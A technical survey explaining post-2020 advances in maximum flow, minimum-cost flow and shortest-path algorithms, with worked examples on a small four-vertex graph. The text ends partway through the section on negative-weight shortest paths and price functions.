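# Faster algorithms for classic graph problems since 2020: maximum flow, shortest paths and the room left for improvement

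## Graphs, running times and the bounds that stood in 2020

Graph algorithms are procedures for answering questions about networks, such as road maps, rail lines, data links or lists of which worker can do which job. Two of the oldest problems are shortest paths and maximum flow. The shortest-path problem is to find the shortest route from one point to every other point. The maximum-flow problem is to find the most that can travel from one point to another when every link has a limited capacity. Textbook methods for both date from the 1950s. The best theoretical running times then improved slowly, and some did not improve for decades.

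These bounds improved quickly after 2020. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gave a maximum-flow algorithm whose running time exceeds the time needed to read the input only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of the input size. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-linear Time* (Bernstein, Nanongkai and Wulff-Nilsen, 2022) achieved an even smaller factor for shortest paths in networks where some links have negative cost. When no cost is negative, the standard method is Dijkstra's algorithm, whose best bound had stood since 1984. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) beat that bound on sparse graphs, which have few links per point.

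### One small graph

A graph consists of n points, called vertices, and m links, called edges. In a directed graph each edge runs one way only. An edge can have a weight, which stands for a length, a price or a travel time and may be negative, and it can have a capacity, the most that may pass along it. Here is a directed graph with four vertices (s, a, b and t) and five edges:

| Edge | Weight | Capacity |
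|---|---|---|
| s → a | 2 | 20 |
| s → b | 3 | 30 |
| b → a | 1 | 20 |
| a → t | 4 | 20 |
| b → t | 2 | 35 |

The length of a path is the sum of its weights. Three paths lead from s to t: through a (length 6), through b (length 5), and through b and then a (length 8). The shortest has length 5, so the distance from s to t is 5. The single-source shortest-paths problem is to find the distance from one source vertex to every vertex. With source s, the distances are 0 to s itself, 2 to a, 3 to b and 5 to t.

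Maximum flow uses the capacities and ignores the weights. A flow from s to t assigns an amount to each edge so that no edge exceeds its capacity and, at every vertex other than s and t, as much flows out as flows in. Sending 20 units through a and 30 through b gives a flow of 50. Nothing larger is possible, because the two edges out of s have a combined capacity of 50. Those edges form a cut, a set of edges whose removal separates s from t, and no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1954 that the largest flow always equals the smallest cut capacity. One of the first recorded applications was military. In the mid-1950s, according to the textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts*, Theodore Harris and Frank Ross modelled the rail lines between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as a graph with 44 vertices and 105 edges. They found how much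 the network could carry and which cut had the smallest capacity, more or less by trial and error.

### Counting steps

Researchers measure an algorithm by the number of elementary steps it takes on the worst input with n vertices and m edges. For a route planner, that is the street grid and traffic that require the most steps. The statement "this algorithm takes O(m + n log n) time" means that, for some fixed number c, the step count stays below c times (m + n log n) on every large enough input. O-notation describes only growth, so c can be 3 or 3 million. A step count of 1,000m grows more slowly than one of m log n, but m log n is smaller on every graph with fewer than 2^1000 vertices (logarithms here and below are to base 2).

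The notation Õ(m) hides fixed powers of log m as well as constant factors, and a running time of this kind is called near-linear. An almost-linear running time is m^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as m grows. The extra factor m^(o(1)) eventually grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of m, but it may grow faster than every power of log m. Duan and colleagues use "near-linear" for m^(1+o(1)), while Bernstein and colleagues keep the two terms separate, which is more useful.

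A near-linear function is eventually smaller than an almost-linear one, but sometimes only at enormous sizes. For example, m·2^√(log m) is almost-linear and m·(log m)² is near-linear. At a million edges the first multiplies m by about 22 and the second by about 400, and the second becomes smaller only when m exceeds 2^256, roughly 10^77 edges. Proven near-linear bounds can also include very large logarithmic factors. Bernstein and colleagues proved a bound of O(m log⁸ n log W), where no edge weight is below −W. On a graph with a million edges and 250,000 vertices, log n is about 18 and log⁸ n is about ten billion. They say they put simplicity ahead of reducing the logarithmic factors, and *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (Bringmann, Cassis and Fischer, 2023) soon removed nearly six of the nine. At the same size, with no weight below −1, its formula gives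 about 12,000 steps per edge. All of these formulas leave out their constants.

No algorithm can beat order m in the worst case, because it has to read the input. Suppose an algorithm never looked at the weight of b → t in the example. If that weight is 2, t is at distance 5, and if it is 0, t is at distance 3. The algorithm would return the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one. Some edges are safe to skip (no non-negative weight on b → a can matter, since b is already farther from s than a is), but it is easy to build large graphs in which almost every edge matters. Because of this lower bound, Chen and colleagues can call their running time optimal up to subpolynomial factors. Headroom is the gap between the best known algorithm and the best possible one, which for these problems needs at least order m steps and may need more.

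### What an algorithm may do with a number

The step count depends on the model of computation. In the comparison-addition model, an algorithm can only add and compare edge weights, and each operation takes one step. The model suits real-number weights, and a proof in it holds whatever their values. In the word RAM model, the weights are integers that fit in a machine word, and an algorithm can apply any operation to them that a processor performs in one instruction, including shifting their bits or using them as memory addresses.

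Sorting n numbers by comparisons alone provably takes at least order n log n steps, but small integers can be sorted faster by putting them straight into numbered memory cells, without comparisons. The same technique speeds up shortest-path algorithms. For integer weights, Duan and colleagues cite two algorithms by Mikkel Thorup, one that takes linear time on undirected graphs and one that takes O(m + n log log min{n, C}) time on directed graphs, where C is the largest weight.

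Some flow algorithms have a running time that depends on U, the largest capacity, and most of these assume integer capacities. Others have a bound that depends only on n and m, however large the capacities are. A factor of log U or log W is roughly the number of binary digits in U or W.

### Dijkstra's algorithm

Edsger Dijkstra worked out his algorithm in 1956 in an Amsterdam café, in about twenty minutes and without pencil or paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Establish the Best Way to Traverse a Graph* (2024). For each vertex, the algorithm keeps an estimate equal to the length of the best path found so far. The estimate starts at 0 for s and at infinity for every other vertex. To relax an edge from u to v, the algorithm adds the edge's weight to the estimate of u and, if the sum is lower than the estimate of v, replaces that estimate with the sum. It repeatedly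 picks the unfinished vertex with the lowest estimate, marks it finished, and relaxes the edges leading out of it.

In the example, s finishes first, and relaxing its two edges sets the estimate of a to 2 and that of b to 3. Since a has the lowest estimate, it finishes next, at 2, and its edge sets the estimate of t to 6. Then b finishes at 3. Its edge to a gives a distance of 4, which doesn't improve on 2, but its edge to t lowers the estimate of t from 6 to 5. Finally, t finishes at 5.

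Finishing the vertex with the lowest estimate is safe because any other route to it would pass through another unfinished vertex whose estimate is at least as high, and the rest of that route cannot have negative length. The argument fails if any weight is negative.

The cost has two parts. The algorithm relaxes each edge once, which makes m relaxations. It also has to find the lowest estimate n times, among all the vertices it has reached but not finished. That waiting set is the frontier of the search; after the first step above it consists of a and b, and on a bad graph it can contain a constant fraction of all n vertices. A heap, a data structure built for removing the smallest item quickly, keeps the search cheap. The Fibonacci heap, which Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan designed in 1984, brings the total to O(m + n log n). (Later heaps, whose cost adapts to the graph, refine the second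 term.)

The n log n term comes from sorting, because Dijkstra's algorithm finishes vertices in order of distance and so produces a sorted list. Quanta Magazine described the 1984 version as having reached a theoretical limit, which is right for the problem as Quanta framed it, where the output must be an ordered list. Someone who needs only the distances has no evident use for the order, but Duan and colleagues note that researchers widely believed a sorting barrier applied to that problem too.

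### Bellman–Ford

If the weight of b → a changes from 1 to −3, the shortest route to a becomes s → b → a, with length 0, and the distance to t becomes 4, by way of b and a. Dijkstra's algorithm wrongly gives 2 for a and 5 for t, because it finalizes the distance to a before it examines the edges out of b.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which several people arrived at in the 1950s, uses no priority order and relaxes every edge in the graph in each of n − 1 rounds. Suppose it goes through the edges in an unlucky order: a → t, b → t, b → a, s → a, s → b. In the first round only the last two edges change any estimates, setting a to 2 and b to 3. In the second round t drops to 6 and then to 5, and a drops to 0. In the third round the edge a → t lowers t to its true distance, 0 + 4 = 4. A luckier order would have needed a single round. Whatever the order, k rounds are enough to give the right estimate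 for every vertex whose shortest path has at most k edges. Finding paths of up to k edges therefore takes O(mk) time, and since a path that never repeats a vertex has at most n − 1 edges, the whole computation takes O(mn).

Negative weights can also leave a graph with no shortest route. Adding an edge from a back to b with weight 2 gives the loop b → a → b a total weight of −1, so each trip round it lowers the total further. Bellman–Ford detects this because one further round of the algorithm still lowers some estimate. Forbidding repeated vertices would make the problem NP-complete, which means that experts believe no efficient algorithm exists. According to the lecture notes for *CS 163 & CS 265*, this is true even if all weights are −1, because the shortest such path then visits every vertex when that is possible. Algorithms for negative weights therefore either return distances or report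 a negative cycle.

Bellman–Ford has a slow asymptotic running time, mn, but a small constant factor. Ignoring constants and assuming weights no lower than −1, mn is smaller than the original m log⁸ n bound of Bernstein and colleagues until the graph has about 13 trillion vertices. The size above which an asymptotically faster algorithm is also faster in practice is called the crossover size.

### Augmenting paths

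Ford and Fulkerson's method for maximum flow starts with no flow and looks for a path with spare capacity. In the example, suppose it first chooses s → b → a → t. The smallest capacity on that path is 20, so it sends 20 units. It then sends 10 more along s → b → t, which fills s → b. The total is now 30, and no path along the original edges has spare capacity, because s → b and a → t are both full.

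The residual graph solves this problem. For every edge, it records the unused capacity in the forward direction and the amount already flowing in the reverse direction, since an algorithm can cancel that flow. The edge b → a carries 20 units, so the residual graph has an edge a → b of capacity 20. A path from s to t in the residual graph is called an augmenting path, and s → a → b → t is one. Sending 20 units along it cancels the earlier 20 on b → a and redirects them straight to t, which raises the total to 50.

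At that point both edges out of s are full and no augmenting path remains, which proves that the flow is as large as possible. Every edge leaving the set of vertices that s can still reach in the residual graph (here only s) must be full, and every edge entering that set must be empty. The flow therefore equals the capacity of a cut, and no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut.

Each search for a path takes O(m) time. With integer capacities, every augmentation adds at least one unit of flow, so the method needs at most as many searches as the value of the maximum flow, and it can need that many. If the four outer edges of the example have capacity one million and b → a has capacity 1, an unlucky run alternates between s → b → a → t and s → a → b → t, gains one unit each time, and takes two million searches on a graph with five edges. Jack Edmonds and Richard Karp found this example. With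 irrational capacities, the method may never stop. In 1993 Uri Zwick built a six-vertex network on which the total flow converges to 4 + √5, which is less than 7, while the maximum flow can be arbitrarily large. According to the textbook chapter, the method is usually fast in practice.

Better rules for choosing paths avoid these bad cases, but another obstacle remains. Any flow splits into at most m paths and cycles, each up to n edges long, so listing the flow path by path can take about mn entries. Chen and colleagues call this the flow decomposition barrier. To run in less than mn time, an algorithm has to move flow without listing every path it uses.

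### The records at the start of 2020

For maximum flow, the newest result was two months old. Liu and Sidford (2019), in *Faster Energy Maximization for Faster Maximum Flow*, had proved a bound of m^(11/8+o(1))·U^(1/4) for integer capacities up to U. For shortest paths with negative integer weights, Cohen, Mądry and colleagues (2016) held the record on sparse graphs with *Negative-Weight Shortest Paths and Unit Capacity Minimum Cost Flow*. They treated the problem as minimum-cost flow, in which each edge also has a price per unit and the task is to send a required amount as cheaply as possible. The reduction uses the weights as prices, sets no limit on the edges, and adds an extra vertex that collects one unit from every vertex of the graph. The cheapest way to ship all the units from s sends each one along a shortest path. Two of the three records therefore came from flow algorithms, while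 the record for non-negative weights was still Dijkstra's algorithm with the 1984 heap.

These bounds took about sixty years to reach. The table shows the value of each formula for a graph with a million edges and 250,000 vertices, with U = 1 and ignoring constants, hidden logarithms, the o(1) and the factor log W.

| Problem | Best bound, January 2020 | Formula's value | Multiple of m |
|---|---|---|---|
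| Shortest paths, non-negative real weights | O(m + n log n), Dijkstra's algorithm | 5.5 million | 5.5 |
| Shortest paths, negative integer weights, sparse graphs | Õ(m^(10/7) log W), Cohen and colleagues | 373 million | 373 |
| Maximum flow, small integer capacities, sparse graphs | m^(11/8+o(1))·U^(1/4), Liu and Sidford | 178 million | 178 |

The labels "sparse" and "small" matter. Once capacities exceed about 62, the Õ(m√n log U) bound that Yin Tat Lee and Aaron Sidford published in 2014 is lower, at 500 times m, ignoring logarithms. For capacities of any size, the best bound was James Orlin's O(mn) from 2013, at 250,000 times m. For negative real weights, the best was also O(mn), from Bellman–Ford. The bound in the middle row was soon improved when *Circulation Control for Faster Minimum Cost Flow in Unit-Capacity Graphs* (Axiotis, Madry and Vladu, 2020) lowered the exponent for negative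 integer weights to 4/3, which gives 100 times m at this size.

These multiples measure how far each bound lay above the floor and how that gap grows with the graph, though they don't predict running times in seconds. At a billion edges and 250 million vertices, the multiple rises only from 5.5 to 8 for Dijkstra's algorithm, but from 373 to about 7,200 for negative weights and from 178 to about 2,400 for maximum flow. By this reckoning, a perfect algorithm for flow could be thousands of times faster on such a graph, while a perfect replacement for Dijkstra's algorithm could be at most eight times faster. Integer weights left even less room for improvement, since Thorup's bound for directed graphs is about two million steps at the smaller size, twice the floor.

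## Maximum flow in almost-linear time

At the start of 2020, the best bound for maximum flow was 178 times m on a sparse graph with a million edges. In 2022, Chen and colleagues reduced that factor to m^(o(1)). Their algorithm starts with a poor flow that respects every capacity and improves it by pushing a small amount around one cycle at a time. It uses m^(1+o(1)) cycles and spends m^(o(1)) amortized time on each. An optimization method determines which cycles help, and a data structure finds them quickly.

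### Turning the problem into a circulation

A circulation is a flow in which as much enters every vertex as leaves it, including s and t. To turn maximum flow into a circulation problem, Chen and colleagues add an edge from t back to s with capacity mU, where U is the largest original capacity, and a cost of −1 per unit. Every other edge has cost 0. A flow of v units from s to t then becomes a circulation of cost −v, because the v units return along the new edge. A minimum-cost circulation therefore gives a maximum flow. In the four-vertex example, m is 5 and U is 35, so the new edge has capacity 175, and the minimum cost is −50 because the maximum flow is 50.

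The difference between two circulations is a circulation, and every circulation is a sum of cycles. So we can turn any current flow f into the best flow f* by adding some set of cycles.

Flow on a full edge can only decrease, and flow on an empty edge can only increase, so a search for cycles has to respect edge directions. Interior-point methods, a family of optimization techniques, avoid this difficulty by keeping the flow on every edge strictly between zero and the capacity. The flow on each edge can then always increase or decrease slightly, so the search can run on an undirected graph.

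### The potential function

The algorithm measures its progress with a single number, the potential Φ, which it lowers at every step. When every edge has a lower limit of 0, the formula is

Φ(f) = 20m · log(cost(f) − F*) + Σ [ (uₑ − fₑ)^(−α) + fₑ^(−α) ]

The sum runs over all edges e, with flow fₑ and capacity uₑ. F* is the lowest possible cost, which the algorithm finds by binary search, and α is 1/(1000 log(mU)).

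The first term falls as the cost approaches F*. The sum is a barrier that keeps a step that lowers Φ from completely filling or emptying an edge, because each edge has one term that grows to infinity as the edge fills and another that does so as it empties. Because α is tiny, a barrier term stays close to 1 for ordinary amounts of remaining room and reaches 2 only when the room shrinks to about (mU)^(−1000). Most interior-point methods use −log x instead. Chen and colleagues preferred x^(−α) because they could then prove that no edge's room ever falls below exp(−O(log²(mU))), which keeps every number in the computation short.

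The algorithm starts with a potential Φ of at most 200m log(mU) and stops when Φ reaches −200m log(mU). The barrier terms are positive, so the first term is then at most −200m log(mU), which puts the cost within (mU)^(−10) of F*. Because all costs and capacities are integers, a standard rounding step can turn this flow into an optimal one.

### Minimum-ratio cycles

Each edge gets two numbers that depend on the current flow. Its gradient gₑ is the rate at which Φ changes as the flow on the edge rises:

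gₑ = 20m·cₑ/(cost(f) − F*) + α(uₑ − fₑ)^(−1−α) − α·fₑ^(−1−α)

Here cₑ is the cost of the edge. Its length, ℓₑ = (uₑ − fₑ)^(−1−α) + fₑ^(−1−α), is roughly one over the amount by which the flow can still increase plus one over the amount by which it can decrease. Multiplying a change in flow by ℓₑ therefore gives roughly the share of the available room that the change uses up.

A cycle's ratio is the sum of its edges' gradients, with the sign flipped for edges it crosses backwards, divided by the sum of their lengths. The minimum-ratio cycle has the most negative ratio, so sending flow around it lowers the potential most relative to its length.

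Here is the four-vertex graph with a current flow of 38, which is 12 short of the maximum:

| Edge | Flow / capacity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| s → a | 9 / 20 | 0.202 |
| s → b | 29 / 30 | 1.034 |
| b → a | 10 / 20 | 0.200 |
| a → t | 19 / 20 | 1.053 |
| b → t | 19 / 35 | 0.115 |
| t → s | 38 / 175 | 0.034 |

The two nearly full edges are the long ones. With the return edge m is now 6, so t → s has a gradient of −20·6/12 = −10. The barrier contributes about 0.0001 or less to any gradient, so every other edge has a gradient of practically zero, and so does every cycle that avoids t → s. That leaves four cycles:

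- s → b → a → t → s has length 2.321 and ratio −4.3.
- s → a → t → s has length 1.288 and ratio −7.8.
- s → b → t → s has length 1.183 and ratio −8.5.
- s → a → b → t → s, which crosses b → a backwards, has length 0.551 and ratio −18.2.

The last cycle is by far the best. It contains the same augmenting path that corrected the Ford–Fulkerson run on this graph, and the algorithm found it by comparing lengths, without building a residual graph.

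### How many cycles the algorithm needs

A good cycle always exists. Adding the circulation f* − f to f would close the whole cost gap, so the cost term contributes exactly −20m to the circulation's gradient sum. Chen and colleagues show that the barrier contributes at most −α times the circulation's length, plus a correction smaller than m. The gradient sum is therefore below −19m − α·length, and dividing by the length gives a ratio below −α. Since f* − f is a sum of cycles, and its ratio cannot be lower than the lowest ratio among them, at least one cycle also has a ratio below −α.

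Pushing flow along a cycle with a ratio of −κ or lower, for any κ below 1, can lower Φ by at least κ²/500. The algorithm chooses the amount of flow so that the first-order estimate of the decrease, based on the gradient, is κ²/50. This push uses at most a fraction κ/10 of any edge's room, which is small enough that the curvature of Φ cancels only part of the estimated decrease.

If the data structure returns a cycle whose ratio is only 1/γ of the best one, then κ is about α/γ, and lowering Φ by the required 400m log(mU) takes at most about 200,000·m·log(mU)·γ²/α² steps. This is m^(1+o(1)) steps for any γ of size m^(o(1)). If the cycles are ten times worse, the bound on the number of steps grows a hundredfold, but the final flow is still exact. Earlier interior-point methods needed only about √m steps, but each step solved an electrical-flow problem on the whole graph, which takes at least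 m time.

In the example κ can be anything below 1, so the rule pushes 1/500 of a unit around the best cycle. The flow on s → a rises to 9.002, the flow on b → a drops to 9.998, and the total becomes 38.002. With natural logarithms, Φ falls by 120·log(12/11.998), about 0.02, ten times the guaranteed 0.002. An augmenting-path algorithm would have pushed 10 units along the same route and reduced the flow on b → a to zero. At the guaranteed rate, the whole descent on these six edges would take about eight million steps.

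The push changes each length in the table by at most one part in ten thousand, so the algorithm can keep using the old lengths and gradients until the flow through an edge has changed noticeably. Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm updates these values only m^(1+o(1)) times in the whole run.

### Finding a cycle without reading the graph

A spanning tree connects all the vertices without forming a cycle, so each edge outside the tree closes exactly one cycle with the tree path between its ends. These cycles form a short list of candidates. With the tree formed by b → t, t → s and s → a, the other three edges close cycles with ratios −8.5, −7.8 and −18.2, and the best cycle is among them. The tree formed by s → b, b → a and a → t gives only one useful candidate, the cycle closed by t → s, with ratio −4.3.

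The stretch of an edge is the length of the tree path between its ends divided by the length of the edge. In the better tree, no edge outside the tree has a stretch above 1.8, while in the worse one t → s has a stretch of 68. The best cycle is the sum of the tree cycles that its off-tree edges close, because the shared tree paths cancel. These tree cycles therefore have the same total gradient as the best cycle. If the tree stretches the best cycle by a factor γ overall, their total length is at most γ times that of the best cycle, up to a constant factor, so one of them comes within about that factor of the best ratio. Known algorithms take Õ(m) time to build a random tree with polylogarithmic expected stretch (at most a fixed power of log m), and a logarithmic number of such trees includes a good one with high probability.

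Building new trees at every step would take m time per step and m² in total, so the algorithm repairs its trees after each update. It keeps the repairs fast by shrinking the graph in two ways.

The algorithm first reduces the number of vertices. It builds a forest, rather than a full tree, to split the graph into about m/k pieces for some reduction factor k, and merges each piece into a single vertex. The resulting graph is called the core graph. Each of its edges gets a length large enough to cover the detour through the root vertices of the two pieces it joins. A single forest might stretch the important cycle badly, so Chen and colleagues compute k forests that together keep every edge's stretch low on average, and draw O(log n) of them at random.

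The core graph has fewer vertices but still has m edges. The algorithm reduces it to a spanner, a subgraph with about m/k edges that still contains a short path between the ends of every removed edge. Removing edges could destroy the good cycle, but Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm can still find a nearly optimal one. Either a removed edge and the short path that replaces it form such a cycle, which the algorithm finds by checking the removed edges, or rerouting the good cycle along the replacement paths gives a cycle in the spanner with nearly the same ratio.

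The algorithm then treats the spanner as a new graph and repeats both operations. With a million edges and k = 100, three levels are enough. The forests along one branch of the recursion together form a spanning tree of the original graph, and there are m^(o(1)) such branches. The data structure returns each cycle as a short list of edges plus some paths in one of these trees. A link-cut tree, which dates from the 1980s, can add flow to a whole tree path in polylogarithmic time without visiting each edge. The algorithm avoids the flow decomposition barrier because it never lists its cycles edge by edge.

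The recursion also produces the m^(o(1)) factor. Every level multiplies both the loss in cycle quality and the number of changes passed down. Using few levels requires a large k, which slows each update, while using many makes the compounded losses too large. Chen and colleagues let the number of levels grow very slowly with m, at most as √(log n), so both the slowdown and the losses stay below every fixed positive power of m.

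### The rebuilding schedule

Each change to an edge splits off a few pieces of a forest, so the contracted graphs slowly grow. The algorithm has to rebuild level i after about m/k^i updates, and each rebuild takes about m/k^(i−1) steps, ignoring m^(o(1)) factors. In the example with a million edges and k = 100, the algorithm rebuilds the first level every 10,000 updates, which takes a million steps, and the second level every 100 updates, which takes 10,000 steps. Each level averages 100 steps per update.

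This schedule would suffice if all the updates were fixed in advance, because a random forest is likely to work well for any given cycle. But here the cycles depend on the flow, and the flow depends on which forests the algorithm drew earlier, so the usual probability argument fails.

To get around this, Chen and colleagues use the circulation f* − f again. The algorithm doesn't know f*, but f* is fixed, so f* − f changes only on edges where the algorithm has changed the flow. Where the change is noticeable, the algorithm makes both endpoints of the edge roots, which gives the edge a stretch of 1. The method can then fail only if the total width, a slightly padded version of the length of f* − f, has dropped far below its value at some level's last rebuild.

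The algorithm cannot detect which level is out of date, so when the data structure fails to return a good cycle, it rebuilds the deepest level, which is the fastest to rebuild. It does this up to a polylogarithmic number of times and moves up a level if the failures continue. Each rebuild of a level that caused the failure at least halves its recorded width, which can happen only polylogarithmically many times, so the algorithm rarely has to rebuild the slower levels near the top. Chen and colleagues analyze this as a game against an adversary who chooses the hidden widths, and they prove that T cycle updates take m^(o(1))·(m + T) time in total.

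### What the theorem assumes and what follows from it

For integer capacities up to U and integer costs up to C, the algorithm finds an exact minimum-cost flow in m^(1+o(1)) log U log C time and an exact maximum flow in m^(1+o(1)) log U time, both with high probability. If U and C are at most a fixed power of m, the m^(o(1)) factor absorbs the logarithms. The theorem does not cover real-valued capacities. Several graph-partitioning algorithms use real-valued weights, and according to *Fast Approximation Algorithms for Balanced Edge and Vertex Separators* (2026), their analyses need extra work before the algorithms can use this flow algorithm.

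Many other problems can be solved as flow problems. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair as many workers as possible, one-to-one, with jobs they can do. The flow graph has an edge of capacity 1 from s to every worker, from every worker to each suitable job, and from every job to t. In a whole-number maximum flow, the worker-job edges that carry flow form a largest matching, so the theorem gives the first m^(1+o(1))-time algorithm for this problem. If the pairs have costs, adding those costs to the worker-job edges turns the assignment problem into a minimum-cost flow problem. Optimal transport, which ships goods from supply points to demand points at the lowest total cost, is already a minimum-cost flow problem.

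The algorithm of Chen and colleagues also handles edge costs that are convex functions of the flow, meaning that each additional unit costs at least as much as the one before. This covers entropy-regularized optimal transport, where an added term favours spreading the shipments out. For these costs, the algorithm returns a fractional flow whose cost exceeds the minimum by at most exp(−log^c m), for any constant c.

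The method also computes shortest paths with negative integer weights in m^(1+o(1)) log W time, a weaker bound than the near-linear one of Bernstein and colleagues. Earlier reductions by other researchers turn several connectivity problems into maximum flows, including finding the fewest vertices whose removal disconnects a graph and building a Gomory–Hu tree, which records the smallest cut between every pair of vertices. *Canonical Cut Hierarchy in Almost-Linear Time via Reduction to Max-Flow* (2026) gives a newer reduction that needs only O(log² N) maximum-flow computations on graphs of size about N, the number of vertices plus edges, so it also runs in almost-linear time.

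### Removing the randomness, and graphs that change

The 2022 algorithm uses randomness to draw O(log n) of the k forests and to sample edges for the spanner. Keeping all k forests would not reduce the problem's size, because k graphs with m/k vertices each are no smaller in total than the original. Van den Brand, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Deterministic Almost-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum-Cost Flow*, recurse on one forest at a time and switch to the next only when the current one fails to yield a good cycle. At least half of the forests are good at any moment, and because f* − f changes slowly, the algorithm doesn't switch often. For the spanner, they replace sampling with an explicitly constructed expander, a sparse graph in which every set of vertices has many edges leaving it. Their bound is again m^(1+o(1)) log U log C, with no chance of failure. For maximum flow with polynomially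 bounded capacities, this was the first faster deterministic algorithm since 1998.

Both algorithms depend on how f* − f changes. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2024 data structure removed this dependence by finding good cycles under any sequence of updates. That data structure led to the first almost-linear algorithm for incremental graphs, which gain edges one by one. Another 2024 algorithm works on the dual problem, where cuts replace cycles, and handles graphs that lose edges.

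Kyng and colleagues replace most of the 2024 machinery for growing graphs with a distance oracle, a data structure that returns approximate distances in a changing graph. They show that the good cycles can be found almost directly from the oracle. After each edge insertion, their algorithm decides whether a flow of cost at most a fixed threshold F exists. All the insertions together take m·e^(O(log^(20/21) m · log log m)) time, where the exponential is the m^(o(1)) factor. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, that factor is larger than m for every m from about twenty up to numbers with more than 10^40 digits.

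### Algorithms without the interior-point method

Meanwhile, other researchers have returned to the classical approach of working on the residual graph to see how fast it can run. They call such algorithms combinatorial. Until 2024, the best combinatorial bound for maximum flow with polynomially bounded capacities was Õ(m · min{√m, n^(2/3)}), which Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao proved in 1998. When m is close to n², this bound is about n^2.67. For minimum-cost flow, the best combinatorial bound was Õ(mn), from the 1980s.

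The algorithm in *Maximum Flow by Augmenting Paths in n^(2+o(1)) Time* (2024) is a version of push–relabel, a classical method that gives each vertex a height, sends flow from higher vertices to lower ones, and raises vertices where the flow gets stuck. The new version gives each edge a weight w(e) and limits the heights to h, so it runs in Õ(m + n + Σ h/w(e)) time. If some nearly maximum flow uses paths that are short when measured by these weights, the algorithm finds a constant fraction of the maximum flow. The hard part is choosing weights that meet this condition while keeping the sum small, which the paper does using a hierarchy of well-connected pieces of the graph. *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* (2025) gives a simpler version that improves the bound from n^(2+o(1)) to O(n² polylog n).

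Neither algorithm handles costs. *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak, October 2026) gives an exact, randomized algorithm that does, in n^(2+o(1)) time. It reduces the problem to rough approximation on directed acyclic graphs, which are much easier to handle. The approximate flow may exceed the capacities by a factor of n^(o(1)), because repeated corrections remove the error. For parallel computers, an almost optimal exact algorithm for maximum flow remains an open problem, but a related reduction in *DAG Projections* (2026) shows that approximation on acyclic graphs would be enough to obtain one.

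On sparser graphs, n² is far larger than m, and progress has come from sampling. *Balancing Weights, Directed Sparsification, and Augmenting Paths* (Li, 2026) gives an algorithm for directed graphs in which every edge has capacity 1. It speeds up each search by looking for an augmenting path in a random sample of about n edges. A plain sample can easily miss the only edge that crosses a cut in the right direction, so the algorithm first reweights the edges until every cut has about the same total weight in both directions. Such an edge then has a large weight and is likely to be sampled. Finding a maximum flow of value F this way takes (m + nF)·n^(o(1)) time, and a preliminary phase that leaves little flow to find reduces this to m·n^(1/2+o(1)).

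Li and Wice (2026), in *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM*, extended these weights to general capacities and interpreted them as a flow. Each vertex gets a height, and the amount on an edge depends only on its capacity and the heights of its two ends. Inflow and outflow may differ, but by at most a factor of 2 across any set of vertices, and at least F/6 goes along the return edge from t to s. An existing method for balanced graphs then extracts a proper flow of value at least F/24. Repeating this O(log m) times on the residual graph gives the exact maximum in m^(1+o(1)) time. The algorithm does not use an interior-point method, but it still needs the 2024 data structure for cuts and so keeps the m^(o(1)) factor.

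### Whether any version is near-linear

Near-linear algorithms already exist for some graphs. One covers planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, and more generally graphs that break into smaller pieces when about √n vertices are removed. For dense graphs, an algorithm from 2021 takes Õ(m + n^1.5) time when the capacities and costs are polynomially bounded. This is near-linear once m reaches n^1.5, which is 125 million edges for a graph with 250,000 vertices. The table compares the bounds at a million edges, as multiples of m, ignoring constants, logarithms and o(1) terms.

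| Bound | 250,000 vertices | 1,500 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| m^(1+o(1)), Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Õ(m + n^1.5), from 2021 | 126 | 1.06 |
| m·n^(1/2+o(1)), Li, capacities of 1 | 500 | 39 |
| n^(2+o(1)), Haeupler and colleagues | 62,500 | 2.3 |
| Õ(mn), combinatorial minimum-cost flow, from the 1980s | 250,000 | 1,500 |

As of November 2026, no near-linear algorithm was known for general sparse graphs. *Multiplicative Weights for Mixed Block Constraints and Maximum Multicommodity Flow* (2026) approximates a flow of several goods at once by solving ordinary minimum-cost flows. Its running time still has a factor of m^(1+o(1)) on general graphs, but is near-linear in m on planar graphs. The reduction uses the flow algorithm as a black box, so a near-linear algorithm for general graphs would immediately speed it up.

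Kyng and colleagues propose a route to such a method. They believe that other data structures that maintain distances between all pairs of vertices in a changing graph could also find minimum-ratio cycles, provided they can route flow along the paths they represent. The current data structure loses a factor of m^(o(1)) in both accuracy and update time, and their goal is one that loses only polylogarithmic factors.

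## Shortest paths with negative edge weights

Dijkstra's algorithm gives wrong distances in the four-vertex example once the weight of b → a drops to −3. Adding the same constant to every weight to make them all nonnegative does not fix this, because it lengthens each path in proportion to its number of edges. Adding 3 to each weight in that graph makes s → b → t the shortest route to t, with length 11. The true shortest route, s → b → a → t, has one more edge, so its length becomes 13.

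### Price functions

Donald Johnson introduced a better way to remove negative weights in 1977. A price function φ gives every vertex a number and changes the weight of each edge from u to v to

w_φ(u, v) = w(u, v) + φ(u) − φ(v)

Along a path, the price of each intermediate vertex is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Every path from x to y therefore changes in length by the same amount, φ(x) − φ(y), and the shortest path stays the shortest. The weight of a cycle doesn't change.

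Take the three edges among b, a and t, with prices φ(b) = 0, φ(a) = −3 and φ(t) = 1:

| Edge | Old weight | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| b → a | −3 | −3 + 0 + 3 | 0 |
| a → t | 4 | 4 − 3 − 1 | 0 |
| b → t | 2 | 2 + 0 − 1 | 1 |

The route from b to t through a went from length 1 to 0, and the direct edge went from 2 to 1. Both fell by 1, and Dijkstra's algorithm now works. Adding 1 to its answer gives the true distance.

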